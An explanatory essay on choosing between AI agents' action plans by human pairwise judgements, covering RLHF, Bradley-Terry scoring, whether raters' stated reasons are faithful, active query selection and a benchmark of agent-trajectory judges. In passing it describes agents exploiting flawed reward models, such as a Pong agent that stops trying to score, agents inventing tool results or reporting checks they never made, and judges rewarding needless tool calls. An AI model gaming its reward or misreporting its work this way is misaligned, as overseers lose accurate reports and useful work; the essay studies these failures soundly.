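# Choosing between AI action plans by human preference judgements, and whether raters' stated reasons can be trusted

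## Pairwise judgements, action plans and stated reasons

Human preference judgements can show an AI system what its developers want when nobody can write the behaviour down as a rule. A person compares two of the system's outputs and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to choose between options or to train the system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control (the mathematics of steering machines). Researchers have tried it on simulated robots, video games and chatbot replies. It also suits AI agents, which act through software tools such as email or file storage. For these systems, people can compare plans.

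An *action plan* is a sequence of steps that an AI system proposes to take towards a goal, and people judge it before the system carries it out. Take an invented case. The server of a small firm is nearly full, and the firm asks an AI agent to free some space. The agent has three candidate plans:

- Plan A archives the old files, checks the copy, and asks the owner before deleting the originals.
- Plan B finds everything untouched for two years and deletes it.
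- Plan C compresses the files in place.

Each plan has a drawback. Plan A is slow, and it stalls if the owner is on holiday. Plan B takes two steps and frees the most space, but an untouched file may be a contract or a tax record. Plan C deletes nothing, but it may free very little space because photographs and video barely shrink.

*Raters* are the people who judge such options, whether paid contractors, experts or ordinary users. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular language models. Chat applications also collect judgements from users by showing them two replies side by side. A *pairwise judgement* is a rater's decision about which of two options is better, such as "A over B".

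Much of the early work asked raters to judge trajectories rather than action plans. A *trajectory* is the record of states and actions after a system has acted, in a simulator or in the world. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare one- to two-second video clips of trajectories from simulated robots and Atari games. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a ready formula, from 900 judgements that the researchers themselves supplied in under an hour.

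Raters who watch a clip see what happened, but raters who read Plan B have to imagine which files are "untouched for two years". A trajectory of Plan B would show the missing contract, but by then the contract would be gone unless the agent had run in a simulator. Findings about trajectories therefore apply only partly to plans. The same is true of findings about chat replies, because raters of chat replies see the finished product.

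Training on these judgements is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its simplest form in four steps. First, raters rank outputs by some criterion. Second, where several raters have judged the same output, the developer merges their answers, for example by majority. Third, the developer trains a *reward model*, which scores new options as raters would. This training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two options' scores into a probability that raters prefer one option to the other. Fourth, the developer adjusts the AI system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the judgements without the last two steps.

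The reward model matters because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Christiano and colleagues' raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. A reward model trained on enough comparisons of file-handling plans could score A, B and C for a firm no rater has heard of. Its scores would also reflect whatever had influenced the raters, good or bad.

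### Why raters compare instead of scoring

People use rating scales very differently, so if a developer asked raters to mark every plan from 1 to 5, a "4" from one rater could mean something different from a "4" from another. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, the experts' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their marks that were extreme (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings agreed modestly better when they compared pairs instead. The correlation between a single expert's ranking and the group's ran from 0.777 to 0.923, against 0.714 to 0.870 with marks.

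In an older paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether comparisons are also more accurate. They ran seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site, with 100 people in each, and randomly assigned people to give numbers or compare pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could judge both kinds of answer by the same standard. For distances between cities, people who compared got 17% of the pairs wrong, while the order implied by people's numerical estimates was wrong 46% of the time. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks.

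Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare items by first scoring each one in their heads and then checking which score is higher. This may explain why comparisons had less error than scores, even though two scores should show both which item is higher and by how much. But none of their tasks involved AI outputs, and the advantage of comparisons was smallest in the task most like judging a plan, which was rating advertising taglines. Taglines have no correct rating, so "error" there meant disagreement between people, and it was 29% for comparisons and 31% for scores.

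In their study of robots and games, Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and they give this as the main reason for their design. Their test of the two formats used simulated raters with perfect knowledge of the task, so it shows what a reward model can learn, not what people can do. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither format was consistently better on the games.

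Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, point out that one binary choice conveys at most a single bit of information. A rater who prefers A to B gives the same answer whether they thought the two were nearly equal or thought B would be a disaster. Shah and colleagues' mathematical analysis therefore finds that comparisons give better estimates overall only when their noise is low enough to make up for how little information each one contains.

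A comparison also depends on which options the rater saw. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often better than the alternatives without being correct. If the agent had proposed only B and C, raters might well have picked C, and the server might still have been full the next morning.

Some developers collect both ratings and preferences. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes an evaluation in which raters scored each of two replies from 1 to 5, could tick common failures, and then stated a preference on a five-step scale. The scale ran from one reply being "much better" to the other being "much better", with a tie in the middle. The finer steps did not change how the models ranked, but they helped raters feel confident in their answers. The developers also randomized the order of the replies, in case raters favored a reply because of its position.

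### Operative reasons, stated reasons and justifications

Shuffling stops a bias toward the left-hand option from skewing the totals, but it doesn't show which individual choices came from that bias, and neither do the choices themselves. Hwang and colleagues illustrate how a choice can leave its reason unclear with a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box happens to be red and the small one blue, and the rater always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit all of these answers using colour alone. If the model then compares a large blue box with a small red one, it may favour the small one.

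The obvious remedy is to ask raters why they prefer a plan. Suppose a rater prefers Plan A to Plan B and writes, "A is safer." Calling this the rater's "reason" could mean three different things.

The *operative reason* is a feature or consideration that influenced the rater's choice. The *stated reason* is what the rater gives when asked why. A *justification* is a consideration that supports the choice, whether or not it influenced the rater. A stated reason is *faithful* if it matches the operative reason.

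The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a closely related distinction between normative reasons, which favour an act, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it and may also be her reason. A corrupt Chancellor could introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing child obesity would still be just as good a reason for the tax, but it wouldn't be why she introduced it.

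The encyclopedia also allows for reasons that explain an act without favouring it or having motivated anyone. Explaining raters' choices requires this category, because a plan's position at the top of the screen may nudge a rater to pick it without the rater ever considering its position. "Operative reason" therefore covers more than the philosophers' "motivating reason", since it includes influences the rater didn't notice as well as what the rater weighed.

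"A is safer" is a good justification for choosing Plan A, because Plan A checks the copy and asks before it deletes, so a mistake can still be corrected, which is not true of Plan B. One rater may have chosen A for exactly this reason. Another may have chosen A because it came first, and looked for something to write when the text box appeared. A third may have liked A because it was longer and looked more thorough, and would have liked it just as well if the extra steps had been "open the folder" and "write a log entry". All three write the same true sentence about Plan A, but only the first has faithfully reported why they chose it.

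These raters differ in how they would have chosen if the options had been different. If Plan B had come first, the rater who went by position would have chosen B. If Plan A had been just as long but without the check and the question to the owner, the rater who chose it because it looked thorough would still have chosen it, even though it was no longer safe. Nobody can tell from a rater's stated reason how that rater would have chosen in these cases, however well the reason describes the plan.

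A stated reason can also be faithful but a poor justification. Suppose a rater picks Plan C because they believe it won't change the files, and writes, "It leaves the files as they are." The report is faithful, but the belief is false, because compressing a file in place changes it. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, since they think only what is true can count in favour of anything. On that view, the rater's false belief about Plan C is not a normative reason to choose it.

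Real choices are less clear-cut than these. A rater may choose Plan A partly because it asks first and partly because of its position. In that case, the stated reason "A is safer" is true but incomplete. An unfaithful reason can also be sincere. People can *confabulate*, which means giving a false account of why they chose while believing it. Psychologists have long run experiments on when this happens.

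How a developer words the request also affects which of these things raters give. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), in which 16 raters compared AI-written research reports, asks for one to three sentences recording "the dominant reason for the choice", meaning the reason that decided it. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a collection of comparisons between AI agents' responses involving someone's personal information, asks raters to justify their preference by citing what would feel invasive or unnecessary to that person. Raters can do this without reporting what decided their preference.

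### What developers want written reasons for

These projects most often use raters' stated reasons to check that the raters are doing their work. The research-report raters' sentences were used only for auditing and quality control, and no model was trained on them. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a large collection of preferences between chat replies, raters had to write a reason for 28% of their judgements during the main phase. The project dropped people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in the same text, or seemed to have used an AI tool to write their reasons.

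*PrivacyAlign* goes further and has an AI judge audit each explanation. The judge scores the explanation's quality, identifies which of the two responses it supports, looks for contradictions with the rater's other labels, and checks whether the content it cites exists. Raters see an AI-written comparison of the two responses only after submitting their own choice and explanation, which keeps the AI's wording out of their first version.

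These checks catch carelessness and fraud, but not an unfaithful reason from someone who read the options. Suppose a rater chose Plan A because of its position and then wrote "A is safer because it asks before deleting". That reason would pass every check because it is specific, argues for the chosen plan, and cites a step that the plan contains.

Developers also read reasons to find out why raters disagree. If one rater prefers A for its caution and another prefers C because staff need the old files at hand, the task description may have left out something about the firm, and the developer can add it. If both understood the firm's needs and one minds delay more, rewording the description won't help. On a larger scale, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of preferences between AI replies, searches the written reasons for keywords and counts "accurate", for example, towards correctness.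 Raters of computer code mentioned complexity more often than other raters did, and the paper suggests this is probably because their guidelines stressed readable code. A keyword count can't show whether the guidelines changed what those raters cared about or only what they thought they should write.

Using stated reasons for training is more ambitious. Hwang and colleagues want the rater in the box example to add "because it picks up the large box", and they train the reward model to attribute the choice to the feature the rater named. This assumes that the stated reason is the actual one. If the rater of server plans chose by position but wrote "safer", the reward model learns to favour caution, even though caution played no part in the choice. That may suit a developer who wants a cautious agent, but it misleads one who wants an accurate model of how raters choose.

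Finally, reasons help to explain a decision to people outside the project. The owner of the firm may ask why the agent spent an afternoon archiving when it could have deleted. The developers can answer that the copy can be restored, which is true whatever the raters were thinking. If they answer "Because our raters preferred the safer plan", they imply that the raters chose A for its safety. That may be false even though A was safer and the raters did prefer it. Coyne warns of a similar mistake in how developers describe their own methods. A company that presents its raters as independent judges, while steering them towards its own views, can seem to shift onto them part of the responsibility for harm that remains mostly its own. Quoting raters' sentences to the owner of a lost contract could have the same effect.

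## From pairwise judgements to a chosen plan

Suppose the developers of the file-handling agent want raters to choose which of the three plans it should use on the full server. The developers have to produce the plans, decide which pairs to show, collect the answers and turn them into scores. The next step depends on whether they want to pick one plan today, score plans that nobody has compared, or change the agent itself.

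### Collecting the judgements

Candidate plans usually come from the AI system. A developer can get different answers to the same request by varying the language model's instructions or the randomness in its choice of words. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected agent trajectories for *Aligning Agents via Planning* by running each task several times with different underlying models, instructions and random seeds. This gave them both good solutions and natural mistakes. Without such variation, the candidates may all be versions of the same plan.

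The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of plans, from three pairs for three plans to 190 for twenty. Raters don't have to judge every pair, because a scoring formula can estimate how plan A would fare against plan C from comparisons of A with B and B with C. But a chain of comparisons must connect every plan to every other, or the scores of unconnected plans can't be compared.

The software then randomly chooses which plan appears on the left. With an AI judge, the developer can control for position more strictly by submitting the same pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues do this and average the two results. A human rater who saw the same pair twice would probably remember the first answer.

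Raters also need to know what "better" means. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen" and added rules for each task. For the one-legged robot, contractors judged movement to the right first and used height only to break ties. For the Atari games, they had to play for five minutes before judging clips. A rule for the server plans might put avoiding permanent loss first and freeing space second. Such a rule would probably make raters more consistent, partly because the developers would have made some of the choice for them.

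Contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded every "can't tell". The same distinction makes sense for plans, because a rater who finds A and C equally good has given the developers information about the plans, while a rater who doesn't know what compressing a file does has not.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A has score a and B has score b, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

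P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Say 20 raters compare A with B, and 15 prefer A. The odds are 15 to 5, or 3 to 1. The score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A scores ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B. Another 20 raters compare B with C, and 12 prefer B. Those odds are 1.5 to 1, so B scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than C. If C's score is 0, B's is about 0.41 and A's is about 1.50.

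Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, so the odds for A over C should be 3 × 1.5, or 4.5 to 1. The model predicts that about 82% of raters would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them yet.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave every prediction the same, so A's score of 1.50 doesn't show that A is a good plan.

With many plans and many answers, a computer searches for the scores that make the raters' answers most probable. It does so by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit. For one judgement between A and B, the loss is:

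loss = −[y × ln P(A over B) + (1 − y) × ln P(B over A)]

Here y is 1 if the rater picked A, 0 if the rater picked B and ½ for a tie. The total loss is the sum over all judgements. If the model gives A an 82% chance against C, the loss is 0.20 if the rater picks A and 1.70 if the rater picks C. Confident wrong predictions add the most to the loss, so minimising it pushes the scores away from them. In 2026, Hwang and colleagues started from the same formula and loss for robot trajectories, then added raters' reasons.

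The formula creates two practical problems. First, if all 20 raters had preferred A to B, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite. Developers commonly add a penalty on extreme values to prevent this. Second, raters make careless mistakes. If A leads by 10 points and one rater clicks the wrong button, that click alone adds about 10 to the loss and can distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This caps every predicted probability at 95%, so the mistaken click adds only about 3 to the loss.

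### When one scale does not fit

Suppose the developers check the prediction with 20 more raters. The model predicted that about 16 would prefer A to C, but only 13 do.

Chance could easily explain this mismatch, because all three percentages come from small samples. If different people judged each pair, a standard test of fit would show a mismatch at least this large about 29% of the time even if the model were exactly right. With 200 raters per pair and the same percentages, that figure would fall below 0.1%, and the developers would need another explanation.

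The raters may belong to groups that want different things. Imagine that the same 20 people judged all three pairs, and that each of them has a perfectly consistent ranking:

- Twelve are cautious and rank the plans A, B, C.
- Five hate delay and rank them C, B, A.
- Two want as little deletion as possible and rank them C, A, B.
- One ranks them A, C, B.

These rankings produce the results above: 15 for A over B, 12 for B over C and 13 for A over C. Each rater is consistent, but no single set of scores reproduces the totals.

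Raters may also use different criteria for different pairs. Plan B deletes files without asking, so comparing it with A draws attention to safety. Between B and C, raters may look at how much space each plan frees. Neither A nor C deletes anything without permission, so raters may compare them on speed, and A is slow. In an extreme case, most raters would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, because A would have to score both higher and lower than C.

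A computer that fits all 60 judgements together will still return scores. They are about 0.92 for A, 0.14 for B and 0 for C, and they spread the misfit over the three pairs:

| Pair | Raters who chose the first plan, out of 20 | Joint fit's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 | 13.7 |
| B or C | 12 | 10.7 |
| A or C | 13 | 14.3 |

Each prediction is off by 1.3 raters. The fit matches each plan's total wins (28 for A, 17 for B and 15 for C), but not the results of the individual pairs. The answers about A and C have shrunk B's lead over C from 0.41 to 0.14, even though no rater changed their mind about B and C.

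If the developers only need a winner, the misfit hardly matters, because A comes first either way. It matters more if they want to know how raters would choose between B and C, or which raters their choice would disappoint. Under the rankings above, five people in twenty rank A last, despite its clear lead. The developers can look for such groups by having the same raters judge every pair and reading each person's answers separately. If individual raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, changing criteria or carelessness is a better explanation than a mix of groups with different rankings.

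### Picking a plan, scoring new plans and training the agent

The agent carries out the plan with the highest score. With three plans and many raters, the developers could count each plan's wins instead of using the formula. The plan that raters prefer may not work better than the others.

An AI judge or a reward model often chooses in place of the raters. Wang and colleagues tested this with trajectories. An agent made four attempts at each task in a standard test of tool use, and a judge selected one. Always taking the first attempt scored 48.71 overall, and selection by the language model Qwen-Plus scored 55.14. A perfect selector would have scored 61.47, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain. But the judge was choosing among finished attempts, which the firm's agent could offer only if it worked on a copy of the server.

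To score plans that nobody has compared, a reward model needs some description of each one. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses a simple approach in which researchers choose measurable features and the model learns a weight for each. A plan's score is the weighted sum of its features. For plans that involve files, the features might be the number of files deleted without a backup, the hours of delay and whether the agent asks first.

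Sixty judgements on three plans couldn't determine those weights because the features vary together, as with the large red box. A differs from B in its backup, its question to the owner and its speed. The developers would need more plans that vary these features separately. A neural network can learn its own features from raw data, so the developers don't have to choose them, but this makes it harder to see what the model has learned.

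The modern way of training an agent on a reward model's scores comes from Christiano and colleagues. They credit earlier researchers with the basic approach and describe their own contribution as scaling it up to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. Their design runs three processes at the same time: the agent acts and tries to raise its predicted reward, people compare clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model updates to fit all the comparisons so far.

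They first tested it on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had a correct reward, which they hid from the agent. On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to come close to ordinary training with the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents improved on most of the Atari games, but with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

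Agents sometimes did better when trained on human judgements than on the official reward. In a racing game, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, which helped an agent that rarely passed one through random exploration. The comparisons were also cheap to collect. The researchers estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

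Training an agent demands more of a reward model than picking a plan does, because the agent keeps producing behaviour that no rater has seen. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, using simulated raters, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long volleys. A file agent might similarly learn that asking the owner scores highly, and so ask about every file. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns.

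### Choosing which pairs to show

Raters' time is limited, so developers want to ask only about pairs they can learn from. If every rater prefers plan A to a plan that wipes the server, repeating that comparison a thousand times won't show how much delay people will accept for safety.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that generates its own questions. It starts with a wide range of possible weights for the features. Each answer makes some of these weights less plausible, and the researchers call this loss the "volume removed". For each question, the system creates the two trajectories whose comparison should remove the most volume, whichever way the person answers. In simulated driving, this method approached the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't create new trajectories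 for them.

But a question that seems useful in theory may be impossible to answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If the right speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, comparing 4.9 with 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference. They also proved that showing two identical trajectories achieves the best possible value on the volume-removal measure. This is because the measure favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and a rater shown two identical trajectories can only choose at random.

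Their alternative is *information gain*, which subtracts the person's uncertainty from the system's:

information gain = system's uncertainty about the answer − person's expected uncertainty when answering

Both are measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose the system considers it equally likely that a rater cares only about safety or only about speed. If it shows Plan A beside an identical copy, it can't predict the answer, but the rater is also guessing, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If it shows Plan A beside an equally slow plan that wipes the server, a rater who cares about safety picks A but one who cares only about speed has to guess, and the gain is about 0.31 bits. If it shows Plan A beside the quicker Plan B, the system can't predict the answer but either rater can answer without guessing, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum.

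Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method in a random order, and rated how easy each one was. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the system produced from those answers. The researchers also propose that the system stop asking when even the best remaining question is expected to give too little information to justify asking it.

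The method relies on a formula for how people choose, which the researchers name as a limitation. Under the formula, a choice is easy if the two plans' scores are far apart. But a rater comparing two forty-step plans may still find the choice hard, because they first have to work out what each plan would do.

Computing the best question also takes time, and the rater has to wait for it. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore produced ten questions at once. Taking the ten highest-scoring questions tends to give ten nearly identical ones, so one of their methods repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one. Batching requires more questions in total, but several people can answer a batch in parallel.

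The best questions also depend on the developer's goal. *APReL* (2021), a software library for these methods, includes other ways of choosing pairs that need less data when the goal is to find the best trajectory rather than to learn the whole reward. If A is already well ahead, a developer who only wants the best option has little reason to keep asking raters to compare B and C.

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and showed raters the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They call their method a crude approximation and suggest that developers should ideally choose pairs by the expected value of the information each comparison would provide.

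### Plan-RewardBench and the judges of agent behaviour

Wang and colleagues' Plan-RewardBench tests whether reward models and language models can pick the better option in 1,171 pairs from agents that use software tools. Despite its name, it compares trajectories, not action plans. Judges see the requests, tool calls and results, so they can check whether the agent's claims match what happened.

The pairs fall into four families. The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two people in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

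| Family | What a good trajectory does | Pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | Refuses harmful requests promptly, but not harmless ones | 51 | 0.86 |
| Tool irrelevance or unavailability | Answers without needless tools, or admits that no tool can do the job | 275 | 0.81 |
| Robust error recovery | Works out why a tool failed and changes its approach | 361 | 0.75 |
| Complex planning | Completes every part of a task without inventing results or repeating work | 484 | 0.71 |

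About 70% of the trajectories come from ordinary agent runs. The researchers made the rest by planting errors, for example by taking a good trajectory and editing the agent's text so that it relied on an outdated instruction.

Model judges, not people, decided which trajectory in each pair was better. Each trajectory received three scores from 1 to 5, based on written rules for its family, and the researchers used the middle score. In complex planning, inventing a tool result meant a score of 1, while a trajectory with one or two repeated calls could still score 4. A further review followed if the scores differed by two points or more, candidates tied, or judges disagreed about a critical failure. The researchers discarded cases that stayed unclear. They then paired a high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one, had a model compare the two directly, and kept the pair only if this comparison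 agreed with the scores.

In the human audit, two people independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. Wang and colleagues take the high kappa values as confirmation that the labels are reliable. But kappa here measures agreement between the two people, so it shows that people can apply the rules consistently. It doesn't measure how often they agreed with the model judges. Agreement was lowest for complex planning, the family closest to the choice between A, B and C.

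The task was hard for the systems tested. Guessing would get 50% right, and the best average was 69.96%, from Qwen-Plus, which had also generated some of the trajectories. The other systems included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and newer models may do better. No system was best on every type of task. GPT-5 was the best on safety refusals, with 84.80%, but got only 45.82% on the harder planning tasks that involved several exchanges with a user.

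Longer inputs generally made judging harder. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several systems did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell most steeply for language models that read both trajectories together. The results above 32,000 tokens probably come from few pairs, though, because the longest single trajectory in the set has fewer than 30,000 tokens.

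The pattern is less regular when trajectories are grouped by number of turns. Average accuracy was 58.5% for one to five turns, rose to 68.3% for 16 to 20, and fell to 57.5% above 30. The mix of tasks may explain part of this, since the tool-irrelevance pairs average only 2.2 turns. Above 30 turns, accuracy was 65.8% for language-model judges and 52.0% for reward models that score each trajectory separately, so the language models' disadvantage on very long texts did not extend to interactions with many turns.

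Some of the errors followed a pattern in which judges often preferred an agent that called an unnecessary tool to one that simply answered, as if more activity meant more help. Training a file-handling agent on such judgements could teach it to open folders and write log entries that the task doesn't require.

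## What a rater's choice between plans measures

Suppose most raters prefer Plan A, which archives the old files and asks the owner before deleting anything. The developers conclude that A is the better plan. Their conclusion assumes that the raters:

- can foresee what each plan would do,
- judge the plans by how well they serve the firm's goal, and
- have a settled preference for the question to bring out.

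Any one of these three assumptions can fail while the other two hold. For example, a rater may correctly foresee how A and C would turn out but still choose A because it is neatly written. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, but usually with clips of simulated vehicles, quiz questions or chat replies, not with plans for an AI agent.

### Judging results or judging decisions

The effects of a plan can outlast its final step. Plan B frees the most space tonight, but the firm may not notice that a deleted contract is gone until next spring. A rater who judges B by the state of the server when the agent finishes will like it, but one who thinks about next spring probably won't.

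Researchers who learn from clips of trajectories have the same problem, because a clip often stops before the task does. Most of them assume that people compare clips by *partial return*, the total reward that the system collects during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare them by *regret*, which measures how far the system's actions fell short of the best ones available. If nothing in the task depends on chance:

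regret = value of the starting position − (partial return + value of the final position)

The *value* of a position is the total reward that the system could still collect from there by acting perfectly.

The two measures can favour opposite clips. Take an invented case that uses the point values from a delivery game in Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Each move costs the vehicle 1 point, a coin earns 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 50. The vehicle starts six moves from the destination, with a coin one move behind it. Its best option is to ignore the coin and drive straight there, for 50 − 6 = 44 points. Raters compare two clips of three moves each:

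| | Drives towards the destination | Drives away and picks up the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Moves still to go | 3 | 9 |
| Value of the final position | 47 | 41 |
| Regret | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 | 44 − (−2 + 41) = 5 |

With partial return, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the vehicle driving away. With regret, it predicts a chance of over 99% that a rater prefers the vehicle driving towards its destination.

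Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's choices better than partial return did. A developer who wrongly assumes that people choose by partial return might explain those choices by inferring that each move towards the destination is rewarding in itself. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake.

The measures also differ in how they treat luck. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' example, partial return implies that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret implies that buying the ticket was a poor decision. Suppose the agent tries Plan B on a copy of the server, and none of the deleted files turns out to matter. A rater who judges that trajectory by its results sees a half-empty disk and no harm, while one who judges it by the agent's decisions sees an agent deleting files that nobody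 had checked. Raters who read Plan B in advance can't be misled by a lucky result, but they have to estimate the risk themselves.

### Beliefs about the agent

Regret compares the agent with one that acts perfectly, but real agents make mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the long one is better if it sometimes drifts. A rater who overestimates the car may therefore teach it to take the cliff road, where it could drift off the edge.

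In a simpler case they work through, a safe action earns 0 points, while a risky one leads to a second choice that earns either +10 or −10. If the agent gets the second choice wrong with probability p, the risky action is worth 10 − 20p points on average, so it beats the safe action only if the agent errs less than half the time. Two raters with the same aims could therefore disagree about which action is better, even if both reason correctly from their beliefs about how often the agent errs.

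In simulations, the researchers varied how often an agent moved at random near a cliff, and the rate of random movement that the software used when labelling its trajectories. Results were usually best when the two rates matched. An agent that never moved at random averaged 7.92 points with labels based on the correct rate of zero, and 3.47 with labels based on a rate of 50%. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, labels based on a rate of zero produced 3.11 points, and accurate labels only 1.47.

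Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs affect people. Before comparing pairs of driving videos, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. In each of the 15 pairs that followed, both videos showed legal driving, but one car was faster and the other more cautious.

People who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers excluded 113 of 259 participants in quality checks. Their analysis covered 46 people per group and used only answers given with extreme confidence. The result is decent evidence that beliefs about an agent can shift choices, but weak evidence about how much they do so in ordinary rating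 work.

The same thing could easily happen with the server plans. A rater who has seen an agent report checks that it never made might doubt Plan A's check of the copy and prefer Plan C, which has no such step. A vote for A partly reflects the rater's confidence in the agent, so the developers could lose that vote by showing raters a bad demonstration. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the agent's known limits, or regularly showing them how the current version behaves.

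### Changing how raters choose

Developers can adapt their formula to the way people choose, or they can try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach with the delivery game. They first taught every participant the point values, so everyone knew what counted as success. Then they tried to move people towards partial return or towards regret:

| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
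|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game, then collected choices in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Significant | Not significant |

In the first experiment, the displayed numbers influenced participants' choices even though nobody told them to use the numbers. In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects of wording were small.

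They were also hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the reward in the clip and the position at its end. Instead, the only significant shift was towards regret, which another question in the same experiment had targeted without success.

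People who had learned to calculate partial return in the same game made choices that agreed more closely with the formula, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to good behaviour less often than those learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of partial return, which can leave the correct reward undetermined.

These experiments make raters' choices easier to interpret, but they also limit what developers can learn from them. If developers train raters to compare plans by the space freed tonight, and 90% then choose Plan B, this mostly shows that the training worked, and the developers still don't know whether the firm should want Plan B.

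Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) tried to help raters notice more with *FARPLS*. They first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm putting cans into bins. The participants often overlooked less obvious details and made up their criteria as they went along. One started with the rule that the robot must not knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up again. He changed his priorities when he saw it pick up a fallen can. His early and late answers therefore followed different rules, although his aim had not changed.

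FARPLS, the labelling system that Lyu and colleagues built in response, marks key moments in each video and highlights unusual features, such as a can passing very close to the table's edge. It begins with varied pairs so that people see the range of behaviour early, and it monitors their consistency. In a test, 42 people each compared 105 pairs. Those who used FARPLS were more consistent than those who used a conventional interface. They also reported noticing more relevant details, but took longer.

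A similar interface could flag the one step in a forty-step plan where the agent deletes something without a backup, which would make raters less likely to miss it. But the designers choose what to flag, and raters who all respond to the same warning will agree with each other whether or not the warning matters. So greater consistency alone doesn't show that FARPLS led people to better choices.

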